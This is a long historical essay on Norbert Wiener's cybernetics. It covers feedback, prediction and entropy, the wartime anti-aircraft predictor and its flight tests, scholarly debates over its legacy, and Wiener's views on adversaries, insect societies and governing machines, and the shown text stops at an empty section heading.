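# What cybernetic thinkers feared about machine prediction and control, and how it bears on predictive AI

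## What did the cyberneticians mean by prediction, control and entropy?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919, chose the name in the summer of 1947 from *kubernetes*, the Greek word for steersman and also the root of "governor". In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) traced the field to monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School, where the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth gathered young scientists to argue about method. He also traced it to his own war work with Julian Bigelow on a device for predicting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

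In the winter of 1943–44 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton, where each group found it could already use ideas the others had developed further. Two years later Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain's cortex, worked with the Josiah Macy Foundation to arrange the first of the New York meetings now called the Macy conferences. *The Cybernetic Prediction* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2021) dates the series from 1946 to 1953. About twenty people attended each meeting, spending two days on informal papers and shared meals. The group included the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the psychologist Kurt Lewin, so the discussions soon extended from nerves and gun controls to whole societies.

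In his 1948 book, Wiener set out the theory and its mathematics, and also his fear that automatic machines would leave the average worker with nothing to sell. Wiener (1950) explained the theory to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The revised edition of 1954 is more philosophical and less political. He returned to the ethics of the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, the year he died.

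Wiener put control and communication under one name because an order is a message. For the control to work, a signal also has to come back showing that the recipient understood and obeyed. The theory is the same whether the messages pass through a person or a machine.

### Feedback

Wiener defined feedback as the control of a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance. His example is a lift that is sent to the third floor and should arrive at a certain moment. A designer could make the outer door open at that moment, on the assumption that the lift has arrived. But if the lift is late, the passenger steps into an empty shaft. The safe design uses feedback, so the door can open only when the lift is there.

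He took another example from gunnery. A gun swings freely in warm weather, when its grease is thin, but lags behind the control signal when the grease is cold or has sand in it. Engineers therefore add an element that measures the lag and uses it to give the gun an extra push. The gun then performs about equally well in either weather, without anyone having to measure the grease.

If the corrections are too large, the gun swings past its mark, the next correction swings it too far back, and the swings may widen until the gun is useless. A simple calculation (not Wiener's) shows when this happens. Suppose the gun starts 10 degrees off, and each correction moves it by a fixed multiple *k* of the current error. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, the errors run 10, 5, 2.5 and shrink towards zero. With *k* = 1.5, they run 10, −5, 2.5, so the gun overshoots every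 time but still settles. With *k* = 2.5, they run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, and the gun never settles, even though every measurement is correct, because the response is too large. Delay makes the problem worse, because each correction then responds to an error that has already changed.

Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether a body could fail in the same way. They asked Rosenblueth if there was any condition in which a patient who reaches for a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable swings. He answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. The resemblance was encouraging but weak evidence, and in 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth tested the idea quantitatively. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it into rhythmic contraction, then calculated how fast it should beat, using the engineers' method for feedback systems that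 have broken into oscillation. They calculated about 13.9 beats a second. The measured rates ranged from 7 to 30, but most were between about 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which seems generous, but he wanted to repeat the work before publishing it.

### Sorting behaviour by purpose and prediction

By then Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay that Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls central to the foundation of the field. They proposed to study any object, living or not, purely by what goes into it and what comes out. They divided behaviour into two classes, then divided the first-named class in two, and continued in the same way.

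| Split | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object is the source of the energy in its output | A soaring bird is passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is going on | A snake strikes at a frog too fast for feedback |
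| Predictive or not | Whether the behaviour extrapolates the path of the goal | A cat chasing a mouse predicts, an amoeba following a source does not |

The word "interpret" in the second row is the weak point, since an observer with enough imagination can find a purpose in anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was vague and, as an operational test, close to meaningless. They kept it because of how voluntary action works. A person who decides to drink chooses the goal of bringing the glass to the mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. Rosenblueth and colleagues also denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed toward any final condition.

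The distinction in the third row does more to make the scheme defensible. The three authors reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that depends on the error, meaning the distance between the object and its goal. An experimenter can test for this by blocking the signal from the goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This definition also answers the old complaint that explaining behaviour by its purpose puts the cause after the effect, because the error already exists when the object acts. Rindzevičiūtė describes the cybernetic view as placing causes in the future, but the 1943 essay does not support this, because it treats purpose as independent of causality, "initial or final".

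Prediction comes in orders, according to how many paths one has to foresee. A bloodhound following a trail makes no prediction, because the strength of the scent gives it only spatial information. A cat chasing a mouse runs for a point further along the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage the third or fourth order, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

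Rindzevičiūtė takes the higher orders of prediction to include anticipating what the target itself anticipates, but the examples in the 1943 scheme do not go that far. Using a bow and arrow adds more moving things to predict. Predicting a mouse that doubles back because it has seen the cat is a different sort of problem, and the scheme has no category for it.

### From one world to many

Wiener defined prediction as a mathematical operation that someone applies to the part of a curve already recorded, in order to estimate how it will continue. The curve might trace the position of an aircraft, the voltage in a telephone line or the closing price of a stock. Wiener used the word "message" for any such sequence of measurements, which statisticians call a time series. His definition doesn't require the prediction to be correct. Rindzevičiūtė complains that public debate tends to conflate prediction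 with certainty, and that critics of cybernetics have often done so too. Wiener distinguished the two for reasons that came from physics.

In Newton's physics, the exact position and momentum of every particle determine a single future. But every measurement is imprecise, so an observer knows only a range of possible starting points, some more likely than others. The American physicist Willard Gibbs considered all the worlds that fit a limited set of observations, rather than just one, and studied how the whole collection changes over time.

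Even when the laws are deterministic, the prediction will still be a probability if the observer's knowledge is imprecise. Suppose a car travels at a constant speed, which an observer knows only to lie between 50 and 52 kilometres an hour. After one hour, the car could be anywhere in a stretch two kilometres long, and after ten hours, the stretch is 20 kilometres long. The car's motion involves no chance, so this uncertainty comes entirely from what the observer did not know at the start.

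This matters much more for some systems than for others. The planets are few, far apart and almost undisturbed, so the spread stays tiny and astronomers can predict their motions centuries ahead. The atmosphere contains an enormous number of roughly equal particles that keep acting on one another. Wiener reckoned that simultaneous readings from every weather station on earth would not supply a billionth of the data a Newtonian account requires, and would fit infinitely many different atmospheres. A forecast can therefore give only a probability distribution over those atmospheres, and even this becomes less informative the further ahead one looks. He thought most sciences were closer to meteorology than to astronomy.

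Wiener also believed that some chance would remain even if measurement were perfect. In the quantum mechanics that followed Heisenberg's work of 1925, even complete data about the past and present determine the future only statistically. Einstein still believed the world was deterministic, but Wiener thought he was defending a losing position. The argument about prediction does not depend on who was right, because it requires only that measurement be imprecise.

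Gibbs's reasoning had a gap that directly affects prediction. An observer has only one world, with one history, and has to get the probabilities from that. Gibbs supposed that a system left running long enough would pass through every state its energy allows, so that one long history could stand in for the whole collection. Wiener said this is untrue of all but trivial systems. Around 1930 von Neumann, George Birkhoff and others proved a result that could replace Gibbs's assumption. If a system does not divide into separate regions that it never leaves, its average over a very long time almost always equals the average over all its possible states. The proof assumes a fixed rule of change that leaves the probabilities as they were. Statisticians call a time series stationary when its statistical properties stay the same over time, and one can safely estimate future probabilities from a past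 record only if the series is stationary.

### Entropy and information

Entropy, in physics, is a measure of disorder. Wiener's illustration is a bottle in two halves, A and B, with particles moving between them. Take ten particles. Each can be in either half, which makes 1,024 equally likely arrangements. Only one of these has all ten in A, while 252 have five on each side. Wiener defined the entropy of a condition as the logarithm of its probability. In base 2 that gives −10 for "all in A" and about −2.02 for the even split. (Physicists more often take the logarithm of the number of arrangements, which adds ten to both figures and changes nothing else.)

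The even split has the higher entropy because more arrangements of the particles produce it. A bottle that starts with every particle in A will almost certainly drift towards evenness, and a real gas has so many particles that the exceptions are too rare to matter. This is the second law of thermodynamics, and it applies to an isolated system as a whole. Entropy can fall for a while in one part of the system as it rises in the rest. Wiener counted living things and feedback machines among such parts, and based a moral outlook on this idea.

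Wiener's measure of information starts from the same picture. Its unit, which engineers now call a bit, is one decision between two equally likely alternatives. The less probable a message is, the more information it carries, which is why Wiener thought clichés less illuminating than great poems. An outcome of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. Each face of a fair coin has probability one half, so every toss carries 1 bit.

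Now take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads carries −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, because everyone expected it. Tails carries −log₂ 0.1, or 3.322 bits. Weighting each by how often it comes up gives the average:

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits a toss

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, someone who always calls heads will be right about 90% of the time. The same bias lowers the entropy of each toss, meaning the average information gained from seeing the result, to about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. If the tosses are independent, no record of past tosses, however long, will reduce this figure.

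Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories reached the same formula at about the same time while working on how to code messages. Wiener was trying to separate messages from noise. Shannon called the quantity entropy and used it to measure uncertainty about which message will come, whereas Wiener called information the negative of entropy.

The two usages are consistent once we account for when the measurement is made. Before the biased coin lands, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and after it lands, the observer has gained an average of 0.47 bits of information. The bottle shows where Wiener's minus sign comes from. News that all ten particles are in A cuts 1,024 possibilities down to one, so the entropy of that condition is −10 and the news carries 10 bits of information. A message rules out possibilities, which lowers the entropy and increases what the observer knows. The terms can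 still mislead, because a stream of random letters has high entropy, which in Shannon's usage means that each letter settles a good deal of uncertainty, but in Wiener's means that the stream is close to pure disorganisation.

Wiener admitted in a footnote that some people doubted whether the entropy of physics and the disorganisation of living things were the same quantity. He put off his answer and said that for the present he must assume the difference lay in the systems and not in the quantities. His subsequent use of entropy to describe life and society rests partly on that assumption.

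Wiener argued that no operation on a message can, on average, add information to it, and he saw this as the second law of thermodynamics applied to communication engineering. Commands lose coherence on the way to a machine and do not regain it in transit, which is one more reason to check the machine's actual state, such as where a lift has stopped. Forecasting has the same limit because a prediction is an operation on a record of the past, so it cannot contain more information about the future than that record does, however good the machinery.

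## What did a wartime gun predictor teach Wiener about predicting people?

On 20 September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity" where he could be useful (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). By December, Bush's National Defense Research Committee had given Wiener a contract to study prediction for anti-aircraft guns, and Bigelow soon joined him as the project's engineer.

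A heavy shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the crew had to aim at where the bomber would be by then. At 100 yards a second (about 205 miles an hour), a bomber covers 2,000 yards in that time. Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit. If the pilot changed heading by just over one degree as the gun fired, the shell would miss. According to the US Army manual *FM 4-110*, the instruments then in service were designed on the assumption that the target would hold a straight line and a constant speed until the shell arrived.

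In its foreword to Wiener (1942), *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, the committee points out that if gunners became deadly against straight flight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. Wiener's report begins with a more basic problem. Even a pilot who is trying to fly straight wanders a little because of gusts, his aircraft and his own handling, and the crew tracking him from the ground makes errors too.

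Extrapolation magnifies all of this. The "memory-point" method, which Wiener used for comparison, draws a line from where the plane was 10 seconds ago through where it is now, and extends it. Its forecast for 20 seconds ahead is three times the present reading minus twice the old one, so a 10-yard error in the present reading becomes a 30-yard error in the forecast.

### Smooth paths and sharp corners

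Wiener's first idea was a circuit that would shift a whole curve forward in time. No stable circuit can do this exactly, but adding stages gives a closer approximation. He tried the idea on Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, using paths made of straight stretches joined at corners. With few stages, the circuit was stable but barely predicted at all. With more, it predicted the straight stretches very well but overshot enormously at the corners, by an amount that grew exponentially with the number of stages.

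A calculation simpler than Wiener's shows the same conflict. Suppose a target's sideways position stays at zero, and then the target starts moving at one yard a second. After the first yard, a straight line through the last two readings correctly forecasts a position of 2 yards one second later. A parabola through the last three readings forecasts 3, and a cubic through the last four forecasts 4. A second later, the cubic's forecast is too low, at 2 yards when the target will be at 3. The parabola and cubic would do better on a smoothly curving path, but here they are wrong even though every reading is perfect.

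Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, reports that Wiener came to regard this conflict as "in the order of things" and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison is loose, but Wiener drew a practical conclusion from it. If making a predictor more accurate on smooth paths always makes it less stable at corners, the designer has to find the best compromise, which requires a number that measures how bad a forecast is.

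### Choosing the least bad forecast

Wiener chose to minimise the mean squared error, the average over time of the squared distance between the forecast and the actual position, because the more obvious measure, a count of hits, is awkward to optimise with calculus. He wrote that he knew his choice had serious faults. A shell that bursts a mile from the plane is no more wasted than one that bursts 100 yards away, but squaring makes the larger error count about 310 times as much. A predictor also scores better for cutting an error from 20 yards to 15, though a shell bursting at either distance would destroy the plane.

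Wiener's method starts with a record of past flight and calculates its autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each value correlates with the values one second later, two seconds later and so on. It then solves a set of simultaneous equations to find the weights on recent readings that would have made the mean squared error smallest, and applies those weights to the next plane. Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method in Russia somewhat earlier, though Wiener didn't know of it until his own account was well under way.

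The simplest case needs only one weight (the example is not Wiener's). Take a stationary series that varies around zero with a variance of 1, in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus fresh, independent noise. Values *h* steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9^*h*. If the forecast is *c* times the present value, the mean squared error is

1 − 2*c*(0.9^*h*) + *c*²

which is smallest when *c* equals 0.9^*h*. The error that remains is 1 − 0.81^*h*, and since the variance is 1, this is also the share of the variance that the forecast leaves unexplained.

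| Steps ahead | Best multiplier of the present value | Variance left unexplained | Error from forecasting "no change", as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 65% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 98.5% | 176% |

One step ahead, the best forecast hardly differs from assuming that nothing will change. Twenty steps ahead, it has shrunk almost to zero, the average of the series, because the present value gives almost no information about a value that far ahead. Assuming "no change" then does worse than ignoring the data and always guessing the average. Older readings don't help either, because in this series they add nothing once the present value is known.

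A moving aircraft's position is not statistically stationary, so Wiener took his statistics from its second-to-second changes in position, treating movement along the course and across it separately. The record he studied had a gap between slow and quick wobbles, at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the quick wobbles to the tracking crew and the slow ones to the plane, and based his predictor's weights on the slow ones. Wiener wrote that whether the next flight would have the same statistics as the last was a question of fact.

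### A light on a wall

Bigelow built an apparatus to produce curves similar to an aeroplane's track. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall of a room, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. The control deliberately gave a false feel of the movement, and it set the second spot's speed when one would expect it to set the position. Wiener wanted a task that nobody could do accurately, because the errors of an overloaded operator had steadier statistics. One recorder traced the gap between the two spots, and another traced the same signal after it had passed through the prediction circuit, which Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted using earlier runs.

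They demonstrated the predictor to members of the committee in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who operated it, recalled that it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the committee's fire-control work, wondered whether it was a useful miracle or a useless one. In an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison says the predictions held for only a couple of seconds and that even ten seconds was too far ahead.

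Stibitz's impression of mind reading is easy to understand, but the circuit could only anticipate how a person under strain makes errors. Its input was the distance between two spots of light. The operator's intention, to keep one spot on the other, never changed during the run, so there was nothing about it to predict.

### Two test flights

Late that summer the committee decided that it needed to know how real aircraft fly before anyone put the theory into practice. Wiener and Bigelow toured military sites without an itinerary or authorisation, and an exasperated Weaver noted that the item should go under "innocents abroad". They came back with records of two flights from Camp Davis in North Carolina, courses 303 and 304.

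Wiener forecast positions 20 seconds ahead by his own method and by the memory-point rule. On course 303, his forecasts were closer at 90 of 134 points, but they scored only 43 hits, while the memory-point rule scored 41. The faults he had admitted in the squared error explain much of this. Course 303 began with some very large errors, and minimizing the squared error put heavy emphasis on reducing them, which turned wild misses into smaller misses. He had also calculated his method's weights from course 303, an advantage no gunner would have in battle. When he applied the same weights to course 304, his method scored 48 hits and the memory-point rule scored 53.

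In January 1943 he reported a second comparison, in which the statistical method corrected the forecasts of a simple predictor designed by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. The method used the records of both flights together and was no longer limited to ten seconds of past data.

| Method | Hits on course 303 | Hits on course 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from a fixed starting point (Bode) | 6 | 35 | 41 |
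| Line from a point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Bode's method with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

Wiener added that he could easily find statistical methods that did slightly better on either course alone, but not on both. A statistician today would say that such methods overfit, meaning they pick up accidents of one record that the next record doesn't share. We can't rank the two better methods from a difference of five hits over two flights, and Wiener himself said that a proper design would need tens of courses and probably hundreds. But the result did show that the elaborate method had no large advantage.

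Wiener named poor tracking and the short span of usable past data as possible causes, but he was convinced that the main one was that the plane could change its flight pattern, whether or not the pilot meant it to, in the 20 seconds before the shell arrived. He expected his method to do better over much shorter times. The guns used at such short range were small automatic weapons, which the manual *FM 4-112* limits to targets the shell can reach in about three seconds. Their crews could watch the tracers and correct their aim, so a bulky instrument offered them little.

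Wiener's own report doesn't fit the kinder explanations people have since given for why the predictor never saw service. Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, writes that the army took a simpler system because it could not wait for the hardware. Rindzevičiūtė says that technology lagged behind Wiener's mathematics. But Wiener reported that results in the field were already much closer to the best "obtainable by any imaginable" apparatus than he had expected, and he recommended putting the effort into faster production and simplicity of use. Bigelow had come to the same view by November 1942, after seeing how irregularly human operators behave. The committee ended the project in January 1943. Mindell puts the cost of Wiener's two contracts at just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of the committee's spending on fire control.

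During the war the army used the M-9, a gun director from Bell Laboratories that still assumed a constant altitude. It worked best against aircraft that flew straight and level, and enemy bomber pilots quickly learned not to, much as the committee had expected in its foreword. In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 had no pilot and was kept on course by an automatic control system, so it suited the M-9's assumption about straight flight. Between 17 July and 31 August the automated guns shot down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of those launched in that period. Much of the credit belongs to new radar, to a fuse that set off the shell near its target, and to the decision to move the guns to the coast.

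### The pilot as a machine

Wiener's predictor failed as a weapon, but Galison argues that it shaped how cyberneticians came to see human beings. Wiener pictured the enemy as a rational opponent whom the gunner could neither see nor question, whereas other wartime portrayals showed a subhuman horde or an anonymous population far below a bomber. The gunner could observe only the plane's motion. The calculation was the same whether a wobble came from the pilot's hand, the wing or the wind, so Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a servomechanism, a machine that corrects itself by feedback.

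The gunner also had delays and habits, which Wiener could describe in the same terms. Galison considers this the decisive step, because a way of thinking suited to an enemy one cannot talk to now covered the Allied side too. Wiener then extended it to human intention in general. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked if circuits could reproduce other mental functions. Wiener invited him to send a list, and Boring sent one with 14 functions.

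The history of the engineering makes this sequence doubtful. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, another member of the fire-control group, wrote to Weaver that they needed to know the dynamic characteristics of "the human being as a servo". A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a gun crew as a negative feedback loop from eye to brain to muscle to handwheel. Both men were describing their own side's operators. Mindell finds that Wiener first mentioned the operator as a feedback element in the spring of 1942, and concludes that he was putting into words an idea already common among the engineers around him. Wiener's data also came from his own side, since colleagues and visitors operated the control in the laboratory and an American army board supplied the flight records. Galison may be right about how Wiener's own thinking developed, but other engineers had arrived at the same picture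 of a person without considering the enemy pilot.

Wiener's report also limits what the predictor could have taught him about an opponent. When Weaver asked him about several kinds of curved flight, Wiener answered that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more bends the path too much during the shell's flight for prediction to be worthwhile. His statistics described the small, mostly unintended wandering of a pilot who is trying to fly straight. They did not cover a pilot who dodges because he expects the shot, the kind of adversary Wiener would later call a Manichaean devil.

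The step from predicting behaviour to explaining intention also faces an old philosophical objection. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 essay's definition of purpose, which depends on how an observer interprets the behaviour. He asked whether a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that as its purpose, and whether a roulette wheel acquires a purpose when someone weights its rim with lead. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that the weighted wheel was purposeful but passive, unlike a guided missile. Their reply keeps their classification consistent but concedes most of Taylor's point, since few people would say that a weighted wheel intends anything.

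Rindzevičiūtė also objects to Galison's reading, arguing that histories that trace cybernetics to militarised control tell "only one side of the story". She says that Wiener's approach to prediction included uncertainty from the start, and that cybernetics also influenced the counterculture and ideas of cooperation between nations. She points out that Wiener doubted that statistical forecasting suited societies at all.

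The gun tests support Rindzevičiūtė on uncertainty. Wiener attributed his poor results mainly to what a plane might do in 20 seconds, and he told his sponsors that the small gain hardly justified building new apparatus. But Galison's main objection is that the model leaves out what the pilot thinks and keeps only what the plane does. A model can do this and still give an accurate margin of error. Galison does not claim that Wiener promised certainty, and he himself stresses that the device failed beyond a few seconds. Rindzevičiūtė's reply therefore defends Wiener against a charge of false certainty but does not answer Galison's main objection.

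### Wiener refuses

During the war Wiener did not object to weapons. He suggested anti-aircraft shells filled with flammable gas, and ways to set fire to forests and grain crops from the air. His last letter on the predictor recommended that the armed forces continue the research as a long-term programme. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed his mind about weapons.

In January 1947, *The Atlantic Monthly* printed "A Scientist Rebels", Wiener's letter refusing to give a guided-missile researcher a copy of his wartime paper on prediction. Wiener (1947) acknowledged that scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously seeks it, but argued that the government's use of science had made this custom no longer tenable. He wrote that the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited powers into the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with them (reprinted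 in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). He thought that, in the present state of civilisation, spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He therefore had to take responsibility for whom he told, and he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

The refusal drew criticism even from admirers. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called it honourable but of limited use, and granted that people with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had attacked it successfully. Fenwick was right about its limited use. In his own letter, Wiener told the researcher that the paper was government property and could be requested from the government. Other members of the wartime programme had already extended the theory, and in 1949 it was published as an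 ordinary book, which engineers later used in a great deal of military work. Wiener himself occasionally consulted for the armed forces into the early 1950s.

But he could still withhold his future help and speak out. In his memoirs he describes deciding to move "from a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity", so that people would know the possibilities and dangers of the new machines. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, warning that automatic factories could put people out of work on a large scale.

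## Why did Wiener treat disorder as the enemy?

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, written for the public, Wiener connected his worries to the second law of thermodynamics. He wrote that the universe was running down and thought it highly probable that the whole of it would end in "heat death", a state of uniform temperature in which nothing new happens.

The second law still allows order to grow for a while in some places, and Wiener thought that living things and feedback machines use information to do this. Besides food, people take in information through their senses and act on it. He thought that whether the machines count as alive depends on how we use the word. In Wiener's view, all order is local and temporary, including whatever people find meaningful.

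### Maxwell's demon

Wiener used a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell to show how information relates to disorder. In a gas at an even temperature, some molecules move faster than others. Maxwell imagined tiny beings, or demons, who watch the approaching molecules and open one door only to fast ones and another only to slow ones. One side grows hotter and the other colder, and an engine can run on the difference. The demons create no energy, but they reverse the evening-out that the second law of thermodynamics describes. Wiener compared them to two turnstiles in a crowded subway station, one that lets out only people who are running and another only people who are moving slowly. A treadmill in the passage between them would turn the crowd's aimless movement into useful power.

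Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that getting information took no energy, so they didn't question how Maxwell's demon could see the molecules it sorted. Wiener pointed out that light has to strike a molecule and then the demon's eye before the demon can sort anything. Light carries energy and pushes on whatever it hits, so the container holds a mixture of gas and light. If the two are in equilibrium, light arrives equally from every direction and the demon can see nothing. If they are not, the demon can see and sort for a time, but collisions between light and gas gradually bring them into equilibrium, and the demon can no longer see. It can keep working only if fresh light comes in from outside at a different temperature from the gas.

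The ground is at 50 or 60 degrees Fahrenheit, but the sunlight that reaches it comes from a body at many thousands of degrees. Plants use this light to build starch out of water and carbon dioxide. Because light comes in indivisible quanta, transferring information always takes some energy, but so little that a moderate flow of energy can support a very large local gain in order.

Physicists have since traced the demon's unavoidable use of energy to a different step, the erasing of its memory. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit from a memory releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. In 1982 his colleague Charles Bennett concluded that a demon could in principle observe molecules using almost no energy, but would eventually have to clear its memory. We can check this with the bottle of ten particles. Moving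 all ten into half A lowers the entropy by 10 bits, and letting them expand again against a piston yields at most 10 *kT* ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. The demon needs at least 10 bits of records to sort the particles, and erasing those records takes at least as much work as the piston yields. So Wiener was right that the demon can't keep using information without expending energy, although he attributed this to the light and not to the memory.

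### Two devils

Wiener called disorganisation the scientist's "arch enemy" and asked whether this enemy was Manichaean or Augustinian. The Manichaeans, a religious movement of the late Roman world, believed that evil was an independent power at war with good. St Augustine, a former Manichaean, came to think that evil was only incompleteness, an absence of good. Wiener's Augustinian devil may take all our resources to uncover, but it does not then change its behaviour to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil is determined to win, and it keeps its policy secret and changes it as soon as we show signs of working it out.

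The biased coin from the discussion of entropy is an Augustinian opponent, because it goes on favouring heads however often someone calls heads. Now suppose that a person chooses the face in secret and has to pay whenever the caller is right. If she notices that the caller has learned her preference for heads, she will start choosing tails. Her safest policy is to pick either face at random with equal odds, and then no caller can expect to be right more than half the time. (The coin game is not Wiener's. His example was poker, where players bluff partly so that nobody can be certain a large bet means a good hand.)

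A physicist can take as long as he likes over his experiments, and nature won't change in response to his methods, so the quality of his work depends on his best moments. A chess player's worst moments matter more, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener said he knew this from experience, since he did effective work in science but kept spoiling his chess through carelessness at critical moments. He thought a scientist had to be naive, even deliberately so, because one who suspected nature of cheating would spend most of his time guarding against tricks that nobody was playing. He quoted Einstein's remark that God may be subtle but isn't plain mean.

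Wiener warned that this professional honesty tends to make scientists the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics. He gave no cases, so this remains a plausible guess about temperament. He also argued the reverse, that people who have learned to see enemies everywhere make poor scientists. This was a pointed argument to publish in 1954, when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists in the American government. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War had adopted a Manichaean outlook and were persecuting their own people as a result.

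Living things blur Wiener's distinction. A germ that medicine seems to have conquered may mutate and come back, as though it meant to frustrate the doctor. Wiener noticed this but treated it as an annoyance for biologists. It suggests that our tactics should depend on whether an opponent's behaviour changes in response to ours, rather than on whether the opponent is malicious, since such changes can happen without intention.

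A human opponent can surprise only within limits. During the war Wiener had told Weaver that deliberate evasion at high altitude was not worth trying to predict, but by the time he wrote the book he was more hopeful. A pilot who turns too sharply will black out, and his training and the plane's controls give him habits that show even when he dodges. Wiener suggested a gun that would learn the statistics of each plane's movements while tracking it, though as far as he knew nobody had built one.

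### Ants and people

Wiener thought that some people admired the ant colony as a model of efficiency, in which each worker, soldier and ruler has a fixed role from birth. He called a human society organized this way fascist, and he discussed insect anatomy for much of a chapter to show why such a society would not suit humans.

An insect's hard outer covering cannot grow, so the insect must shed and replace it. Many insects also rebuild much of their bodies, including the nervous system, on the way to adulthood, and Wiener doubted that much memory could survive this. Insects get their oxygen by diffusion through narrow tubes. Diffusion time rises with the square of the distance, which keeps insects small and leaves little room for a complicated nervous system. An ant therefore has to work from built-in instructions, like a computer that has its whole program on tape and almost no feedback.

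People are built to learn. A mouse starts breeding after about a twelfth of its life, while humans take about a fifth of theirs to reach puberty. Wiener estimated that a person with a long education might spend 40% of life as a learner. By learning he meant feedback that changes a whole way of acting rather than just correcting one movement. A society that fixes everyone's function at birth gives up most of this capacity to learn, and with it the ability to cope with unforeseen conditions.

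Wiener applied the same reasoning to organisations that are considered free. At the Panama Canal, the control room has instruments showing that the towing locomotives and gates have obeyed orders, because a lock master who assumed they had might run a battleship into the gates. In 1777, carelessness in London meant that orders for two British armies to meet at Saratoga were never sent, and General Burgoyne's force suffered a disastrous defeat. Wiener thought that heads of companies, universities and governments ran the same risk if they sent orders down but got no reports back. He said that a businessman who surrounds himself with yes-men, or a laboratory head who resents subordinates thinking beyond their assigned problems, doesn't really want the democracy he praises.

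The biology supports Wiener's argument less than its length suggests, because people's ability to learn doesn't by itself show that a society should let them. His stronger point is that rigid societies adapt badly, so assigning permanent functions would "reduce our chances for a reasonably long existence on this earth". But ants have lasted for about 100 million years, which shows that a rigid pattern can survive very well if it suits its surroundings. His argument therefore also depends on the claim, which he did make and which is easier to defend, that human surroundings now change too fast for any fixed pattern. He observed that one of Columbus's sailors would still have been a valuable hand on an American warship of the 1860s, whereas the inventions since then had no parallel in earlier history.

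### When everyone is alike

Wiener linked entropy to domination when he discussed the "governing machine" that the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined in 1948. He thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself, because it could not account for the vast range of things people might do. It could dominate only a society "in the last stages of increasing entropy", with no statistical differences left among individuals.

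If everyone reacts to a threat or a bribe in the same way, a ruler who understands one person understands them all. But entropy is a confusing name for this uniformity, because in Shannon's usage a uniform society has the lowest entropy possible. If people choose independently among four equally likely newspapers, each choice has 2 bits of entropy, but if everyone is certain to read the same paper, each choice has zero. Wiener was thinking of a gas that has evened out, in which the averages are steady but the individual molecules are as disorderly as they can be.

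A ruler often needs only averages. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to join a strike. Nobody can predict what any one of them will do, yet about 95 times in 100 the number of strikers will fall between 4,900 and 5,100. Variety among individuals therefore protects them much less from a government that only wants to know how many will strike than from one that wants to know who will. The total is far harder to predict if people copy one another, but that uncertainty comes from how they communicate rather than how much they differ.

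### Secrets and stockpiles

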